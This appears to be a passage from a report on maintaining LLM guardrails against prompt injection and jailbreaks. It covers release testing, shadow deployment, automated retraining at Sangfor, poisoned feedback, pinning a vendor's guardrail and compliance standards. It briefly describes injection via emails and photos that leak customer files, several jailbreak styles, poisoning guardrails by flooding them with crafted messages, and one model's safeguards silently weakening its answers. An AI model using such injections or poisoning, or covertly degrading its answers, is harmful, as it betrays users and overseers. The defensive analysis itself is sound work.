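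The limits can also supply examples for updates. When the claim lookup blocks a request for another customer's file, an injection may have got past the classifier and the model may have followed it. The insurer can trace the blocked request back to the email, confirm that the email was an attack, and add it to the next round of training before anyone loses data.

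## Releasing guardrail updates in production

A guardrail update can block harmless messages that the previous version allowed, or let through attacks that the previous version caught. A company that updates its guardrail every week takes these risks each time, so it needs to test each change on realistic traffic and be able to withdraw it quickly.

### Why a small rise in false alarms matters

Suppose a guardrail checks 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. It catches 99% of the attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.1%:

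| | Flagged | Let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 attacks | 990 | 10 |
| 999,000 harmless prompts | 999 | 998,001 |

About half of the alarms are false. Suppose an engineer adds a rule that raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.15%, so the guardrail blocks about 500 more harmless prompts a day. Only ten attacks a day were getting through before, so even if the new rule catches all ten, it blocks 50 harmless prompts for each extra attack it stops. That may be worthwhile if each attack could expose customers' data, but not if it could only produce a rude reply.

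*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar trade-off at Uber. The guardrail compares each message with a written list of what the agent may do. Adding a list of forbidden requests cut the share of bad messages that got through from 4.7% to 2.0%, but raised the share of harmless messages blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. Overall accuracy fell by only one point, because almost half the messages in the benchmark should have been blocked. With the traffic in the table, the same changes in rates would stop 27 more attacks each day and block about 46,000 more harmless prompts.

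An average also doesn't show which customers get blocked. A rule that flags an extra 0.05% of all prompts might be flagging every invoice from one customer whose template resembles an attack. The team should therefore compare versions for each customer as well as overall.

Some false alarms are especially harmful. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams responding to an attack, while the attackers have no such restrictions. Swanda and colleagues at Cisco point to past updates from security vendors that broke customers' systems, including CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, which crashed millions of Windows computers.

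A company may still decide to accept many false alarms for a while. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that people could use the model for other work while it refined the classifier. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, used the new rules to produce training data and retrained the classifier. The update of 7 August cut biology requests sent to a less capable model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and research that could be misused, but doesn't say how many it misses, so customers can't tell how much protection the update gave up, if any.

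### Cisco's release process

Cisco never alters a guardrail version after deploying it. Engineers release each new version alongside the old one, then move customers to it. If the new version causes problems, they can send the traffic back to the old version, which is still running.

Signatures go out quickly, in three stages:

1. Software scans every stored prompt with the new set of signatures and reports what changed from the previous set. An engineer looks for unexpected matches.
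2. The whole guardrail, with the new signatures, scans a large collection of prompts again. The classifiers haven't changed, so the software reuses their stored scores, which makes this step fast and cheap.
3. Customers receive the new signatures gradually.

Releasing a retrained classifier takes days to weeks, because retraining can change how it classifies prompts unrelated to the new attack. Cisco first replays stored prompts through the old and new versions, and analysts study the differences. If they find a systematic error, they can correct it with a signature instead of retraining the classifier again.

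The new version then enters shadow deployment, where it runs on live traffic but cannot block anything. The team compares the two versions' false positive rates, the shares of attacks they catch, and how often they flag prompts overall. If the results are acceptable, customers move to the new version a few at a time.

These tests depend on accurate labels. Suppose the team has 100,000 stored prompts labelled harmless and wants a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, or 100 false alarms. If 500 of those prompts are mislabelled attacks, a perfect guardrail would flag all 500 and appear to raise five times the allowed number of false alarms. Swanda and colleagues therefore say that errors in the harmless labels must be rarer than the false alarms the team will accept. They combine labels from several language models, signatures and people, and human reviewers check borderline cases first.

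The paper is a useful guide to releasing an update without disrupting customers. It says that customer use has validated the system, but it doesn't report detection rates or how long Cisco takes to protect customers from a new attack.

### What a shadow deployment can show

A shadow deployment shows where two versions disagree, but not which one is right. Pal and colleagues warn against treating the old version's decisions as correct. At Uber, a stronger model judges sampled messages without access to the guardrail's decisions. People then review the cases where the two disagree, plus some where they agree, since both could be making the same mistake.

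Suppose the insurer runs its retrained classifier in shadow for a week, on about 23,000 emails. The two versions disagree on 50 of them, and an employee reads all 50:

| Decision | Attacks | Harmless emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the new version would block | 29 | 12 |
| Only the old version blocks | 2 | 7 |

The new version would have stopped 27 more attacks and caused five more false alarms. That is probably a good result, and finding it out took about an hour of reading. The insurer should still examine the two attacks that only the old version caught, because they may belong to a family of attacks that the new version no longer detects.

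The test also let 29 attacks reach the assistant, because the new version could monitor traffic but not block it. For a serious attack that follows a fixed template, the insurer could release a signature immediately while it tests the classifier.

A shadow deployment also can't show how attackers will respond to being blocked, so Uber follows it with a limited release in which the new version actually blocks messages. Uber uses the same frozen copy at every stage, so it releases the version it tested, and it keeps the previous copy available in case something goes wrong.

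Before its release begins, a candidate update has to pass tests on three sets of examples: clear-cut cases that no version should get wrong, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and samples of live traffic. Pal and colleagues keep the examples that prompted a change out of the tests for that change, along with near-duplicates and other messages from the same attack campaign. Without this rule, a guardrail could pass by recognising one attacker's wording. Someone who didn't propose the change also has to approve it.

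Pal and colleagues report that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks under 1% of harmless messages and wrongly allows under 2% of those it should stop. At the volume in the first table, an error rate just under 1% could still block almost 10,000 harmless prompts a day. Their evaluation covers only users who attack the agent directly, not indirect injections such as the insurer's photo attack.

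### How Sangfor updates its guardrail

Sangfor's system, which Ming and colleagues describe, automates most of the work of retraining a guardrail after a threat is confirmed. The guardrail is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters that labels each conversation harmful or harmless. In the published experiment, it went through six rounds of updates, each for a different threat. Three of the threats were jailbreak techniques, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, and three were harmful subjects missing from the guardrail's training, such as help with gambling.

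**Noticing a threat.** Sangfor's security team collects new jailbreaks from customers, its own red teaming, preprints and forums. Harmful subjects are harder to notice because the messages look ordinary, so software also gives each conversation a novelty score:

s(x) = the average of 1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)) over the ten nearest training examples x′

Here φ turns a conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cos measures how similar two lists are, with 1 for lists that point in the same direction. A high score means that the guardrail's training data contained little like this conversation. The software keeps a conversation if its score is higher than 99% of the scores that training examples get when compared with one another.

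If live traffic had the same spread of scores as the training data, 1% of conversations, or 10,000 in a million, would still exceed that threshold. The software therefore groups similar conversations and sends a group to the security team only if it contains at least 30. This keeps the workload manageable, but an attack that appears only a few times won't reach the team this way.

A person decides whether the group is a new threat, a harmless change in traffic or noise. If it is a threat, the team supplies at least 30 examples and writes a description, which must include what doesn't count. For gambling, for example, help with placing bets is harmful, but research on gambling and warnings against it are not. This takes about two hours.

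**Generating examples.** Several language models then produce about 4,000 samples, half harmful and half harmless, in about five hours. For a new jailbreak, the system identifies how the technique changes a request and applies the same changes to requests from a stock of more than 100,000. For a new subject, every harmless sample is deliberately close to the boundary between harmless and harmful, so that the guardrail can't pass by blocking the whole subject.

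**Checking and rebalancing.** Another program checks the labels and requests replacements for faulty samples. The current guardrail then judges each remaining sample eight times. A sample counts as hard if the guardrail is ever wrong about it, or if its average confidence is 80% or less. The system keeps all the hard samples and only some of the easy ones, with a larger share kept from the label the guardrail already handles better. Checking and rebalancing take about three hours and leave 50–70% of the batch.

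Rebalancing matters because the original guardrail made opposite errors on different threats. It caught only 43% of the harmful gambling messages, but for role-play jailbreaks it also flagged 67% of the harmless messages. Training only on the hard samples, which would overcorrect these errors, gave much worse results in both cases. But using all 4,000 samples worked almost as well as rebalancing for gambling and equally well for role-play, so the main benefit of rebalancing is a smaller training set, which saves time in every later round.

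**Retraining.** The system trains a fresh copy of the underlying model on the samples kept from every round so far, which takes about six hours. Because each version starts from a fresh copy, Sangfor can discard a bad one without carrying its faults into the next. A program then determines whether the new version is good enough to release.

### The release rule

The decision depends on F1, a score that combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the guardrail flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

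F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of harmful messages caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of harmful messages missed. Ming and colleagues multiply the result by 100. After its gambling update, the guardrail caught 353 of 357 harmful test messages and wrongly flagged 6 of 399 harmless ones, so its F1 was 100 × 706 / (706 + 6 + 4), or 98.6.

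| Result | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| F1 of at least 95 on the new threat, and no older threat down by more than 5 points | Release |
| F1 below 90 on the new threat | Generate new samples and retrain |
| Anything else | Further training on the guardrail's mistakes, then test again |

The further training takes about eight hours. If the guardrail fails a second time after either remedy and can't recover, the security team takes over.

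A guardrail can score a high F1 on a balanced test and still cause too many false alarms in production. One with the gambling update's error rates would catch 989 of the 1,000 attacks in the first table, but it would cause about 15,000 false alarms, and its F1 would fall to about 12. Sangfor probably gets far fewer false alarms on real traffic, because many of the harmless messages in its test are ones that the guardrail had wrongly flagged or that the team wrote to be difficult. But the published rule doesn't measure false alarms on ordinary traffic. A company that copies the rule should add the false positive rate from a shadow deployment, as Cisco does.

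The limit on older threats also has a loophole, because it compares each version only with the one before. A score could fall from 98 to 93 and then to 88 without breaking the rule. This didn't happen in the six published rounds, where the score for classical Chinese went from 96.7 just after its own update to 96.2 at the end. Comparing each new version with the best earlier score would close the loophole.

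### How much time the system saves

One round takes 16 hours, or 24 with the further training. Sangfor's security team used to spend 40 to 90 hours on each threat, repeatedly labelling data, training and inspecting the failures. Ming and colleagues say the new system needs roughly a fifth of the time, but by their figures the share could be anywhere from 18% (16 hours against 90) to 60% (24 against 40). Human work has fallen by more than the total time, to about two hours for a typical threat.

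The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time before somebody notices the threat. They also exclude the final release review, which still partly determines how quickly updates are released. Customers may therefore wait considerably longer for protection.

From April to June 2026, which Ming and colleagues count as two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. At its previous capacity of three or four a month, the team would have handled about half. The system failed twice on the remaining threat, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write its samples are weak in such languages. The security team had to take over. Translating attacks into less common languages is a well-known technique, so a company that automates its updates should keep people who can handle those languages or have a specialist on call.

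Ming and colleagues also compare the final guardrail with eight static ones from other developers, which scored lower on all six threats. This is weak evidence for the system, since only Sangfor's guardrail had been trained on those threats. Before the updates, at least one rival beat Sangfor's guardrail on every threat, partly because Sangfor had chosen threats that its guardrail missed. On gambling, Sangfor's original guardrail scored 52.4 and the best rival scored 84.2.

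Manual updating is a fairer comparison, because the team was updating the same guardrail to handle the same threats. The automated system matched or beat the team's F1 for every threat. Sangfor supplied both sets of results, though, and the paper doesn't report how many people worked on the manual updates. Ming and colleagues also ran AdaptiveGuard, which never adapted to two of the harmful subjects because its detector didn't flag them as unusual.

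Tests on published jailbreaks provide some evidence from outside Sangfor's traffic, but their F1 scores don't account for false alarms because the test sets contain no harmless messages. On one set of 500 attacks written in mathematical notation, the final F1 of 92.4 means the guardrail caught about 86% of them. The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it would not learn from an attacker who gradually gets a model to comply over a long conversation.

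### Poisoned feedback

A guardrail that learns from live traffic learns partly from attackers, who can corrupt it with misleading examples, as Huang and colleagues showed. An attacker might send attacks that the system will label harmless, or put a harmless feature, such as a competitor's name, in a group of suspicious messages so that the guardrail learns to block messages that contain it.

Sangfor could start each round automatically, but Ming and colleagues chose to keep human confirmation to make poisoning harder. That protection is well worth two hours of work per threat. But the reviewer confirms only a description and a few dozen examples, which the system turns into thousands of samples that people may never read. If all the examples share an irrelevant feature and the reviewer doesn't notice, the samples may share it too.

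One attacker can also easily send 30 similar messages. Uber removes duplicates, records where each example came from and limits how many it takes from any one source. If Sangfor counted at most three messages per account, an attacker would need at least ten accounts to fill a group of 30. This wouldn't stop a determined attacker, but the attempt would take more effort and be easier to spot.

Uber also prevents the program that proposes guardrail changes from editing the labels, approving its own proposals or changing the live guardrail. An attacker who influences a proposal would still have to get it past tests on separate data and a human reviewer.

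Rollback removes a poisoned version from service but doesn't clean the training data. Sangfor's next version would learn from the same samples, because each round trains on the data from every earlier one. The team needs to know which samples came from the bad round so it can delete them before retraining.

### Who decides what is harmful

Sangfor's training data covers ten kinds of harmful content, which reflect the legal requirements where the company operates. Some, such as terrorism and discrimination, are common in other countries' guardrails. Others are political, including damage to the country's international reputation and "subversion of state power", which covers denial of fundamental state institutions.

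One of the six published updates trained the guardrail to block false claims about which country a territory belongs to. The guardrail's F1 on these claims rose from 21.6 to 99.0. The published examples include the obviously false claim that the Chinese city of Chongqing belongs to South Korea. The same method would work just as well to block claims about a disputed territory or criticism of a government. F1 measures only how closely the guardrail agrees with its labels, so it can't show whether the labels are right.

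Fast updates make it more important to control which topics guardrails block, because a company that can block a new jailbreak within a day can suppress a new political topic just as quickly. A reviewer who is good at recognising attacks may not be the right person to decide what customers can discuss. A company could require separate approval for any change to the list of forbidden topics and tell users what the list contains.

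Commercial interests can raise the same question. Willison (2026) describes an outcry over a policy in the documentation for Fable 5. When the model's safeguards detected requests about developing advanced language models, they made the answers less effective without telling the user. In June 2026, Anthropic kept the restriction but agreed to make it visible by sending such requests to another model. Anthropic said it could aim invisible safeguards more narrowly and release them quickly with few false alarms, while visible ones have to withstand probing. It said choosing invisible safeguards was the wrong trade-off. Willison would prefer Anthropic to drop the restriction.

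### When a vendor controls the guardrail

Most companies that deploy a model can't run a vendor's release process, but they can find out when the vendor's guardrail changes and limit any damage the change causes.

**Pinning the version** means staying on a specified version until the customer chooses to move. Cisco's design would allow this because old and new versions can run side by side. The insurer could stay on the old version for two weeks while it tests the new one. It shouldn't stay much longer, since an unchanged guardrail gradually misses more attacks.

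Pinning a model doesn't necessarily pin its guardrail. Anthropic changed Fable 5's hacking classifier in the summer of 2026 and its biology classifier in August, without changing the model's name. A customer who specified Fable 5 would have seen more refusals of harmless coding requests after the hacking classifier update and far fewer refusals of biology questions after the biology classifier update. The insurer should ask each vendor whether customers can pin the guardrail separately and how much notice they get before it changes.

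The insurer could keep the same 300 attacks and 2,000 harmless emails and rerun them every week and after each announced update. It should test through the product it uses. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the safeguards on its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, differ from those in Codex. It also says that the checks may flag legitimate security work while OpenAI is calibrating them, and that an account may temporarily lose some access during a review.

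A test of this size can detect only large changes in false alarms. If the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the expected number of false alarms in 2,000 emails goes from 2 to 20, which is easy to see. A rise to 0.15% adds only one. The insurer can look for smaller changes in its live traffic. Its guardrail normally blocks about 46 emails a week, so a week with 80 would be worth investigating even if no vendor had announced anything.

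The insurer can count rerouted and refused requests and ask the vendor about any sudden rise. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the API's request logs show which model answered when OpenAI has rerouted a request. Anthropic said in June that flagged API requests to Fable 5 would come with a reason for the refusal. These counts would miss an invisible restriction, so the tests should also include ordinary tasks with known good answers, which would reveal a drop in quality.

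A purchased guardrail can also stop working. Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) records intermittent failures in the product's unsafe-topic detection on 27 October 2026. A weekly test could easily miss such a fault, so the insurer could send the guardrail a harmless copy of a known attack every five minutes and raise an alarm if it gets through. If detection failed at random a tenth of the time, the 12 tests in an hour would have about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of catching the fault. The insurer also has to decide in advance whether the assistant should keep working without its guardrail or hold its replies until detection recovers.

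If the insurer's weekly test shows that an update has made its vendor's guardrail miss scanned letters with hidden instructions, the insurer can return to the pinned version, if there is one, and report the problem along with the test results. If it can't go back, it can tighten permissions by having employees approve replies to emails with attachments until the vendor fixes the guardrail. That is too much work to do all the time, so the insurer should turn on the approval switch only when a test fails, but keep it ready and rehearse using it.

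## What standards and laws require

As of December 2026, very little binding law deals directly with guardrails. Most texts that mention prompt injection by name are voluntary, and some are still drafts. But a voluntary standard can become an obligation if a customer writes it into a contract.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts many of its strictest duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. According to Scrut's *AI Compliance*, Article 15, which covers robustness and cybersecurity, requires these systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use or performance".

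Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention prompt injection or jailbreaks, but it probably covers both, since it addresses inputs designed to make a model err. Indirect injection also fits the article's wording well because an outsider changes what the system does. A jailbreak fits less obviously, since the person who types it is often an authorised user. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions, which it says earlier legal research had largely overlooked.

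Providers don't have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

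One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* summarises a draft standard on AI cybersecurity, which gives criteria for deciding whether a measure deals adequately with a vulnerability. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that products made to it meet the legal requirements it covers, so the draft is a good early guide to what Article 15 will mean in practice.

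Once the rules apply, Article 20 will require a provider to take corrective action immediately if it has reason to believe that its system breaks them. One successful injection won't necessarily break the rules, because Article 15 requires an appropriate level of security rather than immunity to every attack.

The insurer's email assistant would probably not be high-risk. The Act's list includes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance, but not software that answers emails about claims.

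### The largest general-purpose models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their providers must carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Cooley notes that the postponement did not change these duties. They have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

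Providers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to safeguards that can withstand jailbreaking. They also commit to updating a report on their most capable models, generally at least every six months. A signatory could meet this reporting deadline without changing any guardrails.

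These duties concern large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so they probably would not cover the photo attack on the insurer's assistant, which leaks one customer's file at a time.

### The new ban and reported jailbreaks

The July regulation also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. This ban comes much closer to requiring guardrail updates. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

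The ban also covers systems built for other purposes. Cooley explains that a provider may not put a system on the EU market if it foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct any misuse that the provider observes or others report.

The European Parliament and Council list "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible safeguards in recital 12, which explains the law but doesn't create duties. Under the recital, a provider that sees or hears of people getting round a safeguard should take corrective measures that are reasonable for that system. For example, a company can update a guardrail on its own website but not the copies of an open-source model on other people's computers.

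Safeguards are adequate under the recital if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Because the state of the art changes, a provider that ignored new jailbreaks would struggle to show that last year's guardrail was still adequate. This is the closest binding law comes to requiring companies to track new techniques, but it applies only to these two kinds of material.

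Testing such a guardrail is legally risky because a successful attack may produce illegal images. Recital 13 allows for legitimate red teaming where national law provides a defence.

### ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and outside auditors certify companies against it. The 2022 edition added control 5.7, which requires that information about security threats be "collected and analysed to produce threat intelligence", as quoted in *ISO 27001 5.7 Threat Intelligence Requirement*. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, explains how to do this.

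Cisco Talos' *Implementing an ISO-compliant threat intelligence program* calls ISO's threat intelligence control "not onerous". ISACA's *A Guide to the Updated ISO/IEC 27002:2022 Standard, Part 1* says ISO requires no documentation for it, though it recommends putting rules on threat intelligence into supplier policies and incident procedures.

The page that quotes the control advises staff to sign up for mailing lists from CISA or a similar organisation. The lists would cover collection, but someone still has to analyse the messages. Official bulletins and CVE feeds leave out most jailbreaks, so a certified company that uses language models also needs sources that cover them.

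ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same kind of management system to AI, and organizations can be certified to it too. The Art of Service's *ISO 27002:2022* matches the threat intelligence control to clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, a general clause on risks and opportunities. This suggests that the AI standard has no specific equivalent, so the older security standard is more useful for tracking attacks.

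Both standards require corrective action after a "nonconformity", meaning a failure to meet a requirement. The company must deal with the failure, consider its cause and check whether the correction worked. A successful injection counts as a nonconformity only if it breaks a requirement that applies to the company. If the insurer wrote a rule that the assistant must never disclose one customer's data to another, the photo attack would be a nonconformity and the insurer would have to take corrective action.

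### SOC 2, the AI Controls Matrix and HITRUST

Companies that buy software services often ask the supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses the supplier's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The security criteria cover how the supplier detects exposure to newly discovered vulnerabilities and how it tests and approves changes. They don't mention prompt injection or set a testing interval.

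A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked throughout a period, which auditors call operating effectiveness. A guardrail vendor could have a clean report of either type without any control aimed at jailbreaks, so a buyer should check the report's list of controls for one.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, publishes a voluntary AI Controls Matrix with separate guidelines for each part of the supply chain. Its *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* calls for an independent audit at least every 12 months, and again after significant changes or when new risks emerge. It says auditors should look for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists. The *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* includes checks on adversarial threats and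 the integrity of updates.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* has auditors confirm that the company tracks and closes "audit findings" (problems an auditor has reported) and documents the corrections. A jailbreak that a red team discovers may not be included unless the company chooses to track it the same way.

HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme, links testing to countermeasures more directly in a draft requirement for AI systems. Organisations would have to carry out security assessments such as red teaming at least once a year, then take whatever countermeasures they consider necessary based on the results. They would also decide how soon to take them.

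### AIUC-1 and quarterly testing

AIUC-1 is a private standard specifically for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) describes the certification process in its July 2026 response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Accredited outside auditors assess an agent's controls, and AIUC runs recurring technical tests and then issues the certificate. AIUC reassesses each agent annually.

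LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* summarises the 49 controls in the January 2026 version. AIUC released a newer version on 15 July. In the January version, control B001 requires qualified third parties to test an agent against adversarial inputs and prompt injection, and B002 requires real-time detection of such attacks. Third parties must also test the following at least every three months:

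- harmful outputs
- outputs outside the agent's intended scope
- other high-risk outputs that the company has defined
- made-up information
- unauthorised or otherwise unsafe use of tools

LatticeFlow gives no interval for the prompt injection tests. AIUC-1's *Security*, which appears to be an unofficial summary, says the red teaming and the updates to detection rules are both quarterly. If that is right, AIUC-1 is the only text discussed here that sets a schedule for changing a defence. A company considering certification should check the interval in the current official version.

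Other controls require the company to test any significant change to the agent before release, name a person responsible for it and record the approval with supporting evidence. LatticeFlow's summary doesn't include a rule requiring such a change after each successful attack.

AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests and issues the certificates, so it has a commercial interest in companies passing. It discloses an interest in the adoption of third-party assurance, and warns that relying on a few assessors or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) argues that ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the AI Act don't by themselves provide technical testing of agents. Drata sells software that supports AIUC-1, but its argument is mostly sound. Article 55 of the AI Act requires adversarial testing only for the largest models, and a company can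 still build an insecure agent on a well-tested model.

### NIST's guidance

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* reports that version 1.0 was still current in spring 2026, with a revision pending. It also lists Texas among the states whose safe harbour provisions refer to the framework, so following the framework may help a company defend itself in court there.

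The framework's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, covers direct and indirect prompt injection. But AI Era's *NIST AI 600-1* points out that the profile dates from July 2024 and doesn't cover agents, where injections are most dangerous.

A newer draft is much more useful to a team that maintains guardrails. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) apply NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. They recommend collecting threat intelligence from sources such as OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. They also note that new jailbreaks and injection techniques are more likely to appear in AI research publications than in other security sources. That is a good reason not to follow Cisco's priority score in marking down every preprint.

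Under the draft, organisations should also identify improvements from AI red teaming and from joint tests with their suppliers, and use version control to record every change to software, settings or training data. Megas and colleagues warn that the effect of a small change to a model can be impossible to predict without making the change and testing the result. They also caution that an F1 score can hide the errors an organisation cares about most, which is a weakness of Sangfor's release rule.

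The draft gives each recommendation a proposed priority from 1, the highest, to 3. For organisations securing their own AI systems, recording vulnerabilities gets a 1, collecting threat intelligence a 2 and learning from security tests a 3. The draft says that standard security practice applies to learning from tests, so the 3 probably doesn't mean that tests are unimportant, but a busy team could easily take it as a reason to leave red-team results until last.

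NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* is still a preliminary draft. It says the agency held working sessions in April and May 2026 and is reviewing comments. The new name follows a 29 September executive order requiring US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Anyone searching for NIST's recent work may need both terms.

NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists planned overlays for language-model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. So far NIST has published only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

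### Guidance for financial firms

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted in 2026 on how financial firms should adopt AI. Its recommendations don't bind firms directly. According to AIUC's response, the consultation report covers red teaming, memory poisoning, repeated testing and monitoring suppliers' updates. It also encourages firms to share information about threats and near-misses.

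AIUC, an insurer, suggested that the FSB gather its scattered material on agents into one set of objectives, including preventing or detecting prompt injection. It also wants firms to reassess an agent when its guardrail, its permissions or the threats it faces change. Such reassessments would suit AIUC because a new technique can make an agent unsafe even if nobody has altered it.

AIUC adds that a supplier's certificate doesn't show that a particular deployment is properly configured. For example, the developer of the insurer's model could meet every duty under Article 55 even if the insurer gave its assistant access to every customer's file.

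### How the texts compare

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Mentions injection or jailbreaks | Monitoring of new techniques | Testing interval | Link from finding to fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law; applies from December 2027 | No | Not specifically | None | Corrective action if the system breaks the Act |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Law; enforceable since August 2026 | No | Not specifically | None | Duty to reduce systemic risks |
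| Code of Practice | Voluntary | Jailbreaks | As part of monitoring systemic risks | None fixed for guardrails | Safeguards must withstand attack |
| AI Act, new Article 5 ban | Law since 2 December 2026 | Circumvention, in a recital | Observed and reported misuse | None | Yes, for two kinds of material |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Certifiable | No | Security threats in general | None for attacks | If the attack breaks a requirement |
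| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Certifiable | No | AI risks in general | None for attacks | If the attack breaks a requirement |
| SOC 2 | Independent accountant's report | No | Newly discovered vulnerabilities | None | General correction of weak controls |
| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Voluntary | Guidelines cover adversarial threats | Emerging risks can prompt an audit | Audit every 12 months | For audit findings |
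| HITRUST draft | Draft for a certification scheme | Covers AI-specific threats | Not specifically | At least yearly | Yes, as the organisation sees fit |
| AIUC-1 | Private certification | Both | Quarterly rule updates, by an unofficial summary | Three months for several tests | Controls on changes, but no explicit link |
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Voluntary | Prompt injection | AI risks in general | None | General advice to respond to risks |
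| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Both | Recommended | None | Recommended |

### No deadline for updating a guardrail

None of these texts sets a fixed number of days for a company to update its guardrail after a finding. The AI Act requires immediate correction in some cases and reasonable measures in others, and AIUC-1's quarterly updates happen whether or not anyone has found a new attack.

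Requiring tests at set intervals is a poor substitute for setting a deadline to respond to new techniques. If a new technique is equally likely to appear on any day, the average wait until the next scheduled test is about six and a half weeks with quarterly testing and six months with annual testing, and fixing the weakness takes more time. Sangfor's system can retrain a guardrail within a day, so a company could pass every scheduled test while responding far more slowly than the technology allows.

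Setting a single legal deadline for all companies to update their guardrails would be a mistake. A new attack signature can go out within hours, but a retrained classifier may need weeks of checks, and a company that uses a vendor's guardrail has to wait for the vendor to update it. A team rushing to meet the deadline might release an update that blocks thousands of harmless messages.

A better rule would require each company to set its own deadlines based on severity, with separate ones for containing an attack and fixing the weakness. The insurer could give itself 24 hours to contain a critical finding, for example by turning on employee approval, and 30 days to release a tested fix. Missing a deadline would be a nonconformity under ISO/IEC 27001 if the insurer had made the deadlines part of its certified security system. If it listed them among its controls for a SOC 2 report, the accountant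 could test whether it met them.

A company could abuse the freedom to set its own deadlines by giving itself a year to fix everything. A certificate may show only that the company met those deadlines, so its customers should ask what they are.

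## The evidence an auditor examines

A company that sets its own deadlines for updating a guardrail has to show that it meets them. The team needs to keep records as it works, because nobody can reliably reconstruct months later why an analyst dismissed an advisory.

### Design and operating effectiveness

An auditor has to judge whether the process would catch new techniques if everyone followed it (design effectiveness) and whether people did follow it throughout the period under review (operating effectiveness). A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers both.

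GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual*, which the US Government Accountability Office wrote for audits of federal agencies, distinguishes three kinds of deficiency. The insurer's process for its email assistant could have any of them:

- **Design:** a necessary control is missing, or it wouldn't achieve its purpose even if it worked as intended. For example, the insurer might follow only CVE feeds, which leave out most jailbreaks.
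- **Implementation:** the company designed a suitable control but never put it in place, or built something different. The insurer's procedure might call for a retest after every fix, although nobody has set one up.
- **Operation:** the control works inconsistently, or the person in charge of it lacks the authority or skill. The insurer's analysts might assess every report until August, then stop for six weeks while a colleague is on leave.

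The remedies differ. Hiring another analyst would prevent the gap in August, but it wouldn't help a team that reads the wrong sources.

Companies often offer auditors a policy, a subscription to a threat feed or a slide of the OWASP categories. A company could produce all three without having changed its guardrail for two years. A policy that reads "we monitor emerging AI threats" names no source, owner or deadline, so an auditor can't judge the design from it. The subscription shows that the company received reports, but not that anyone read them. The slide shows only that someone at the company knows prompt injection exists.

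*AI Audit* (2026), from the security professionals' body ISC2, lists prompt injection defences among the controls to evaluate and says organisations must show that controls work in practice. A speaker at ISACA's 2025 European conference similarly warned against limiting AI audits to checkbox exercises, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Need Security Training*.

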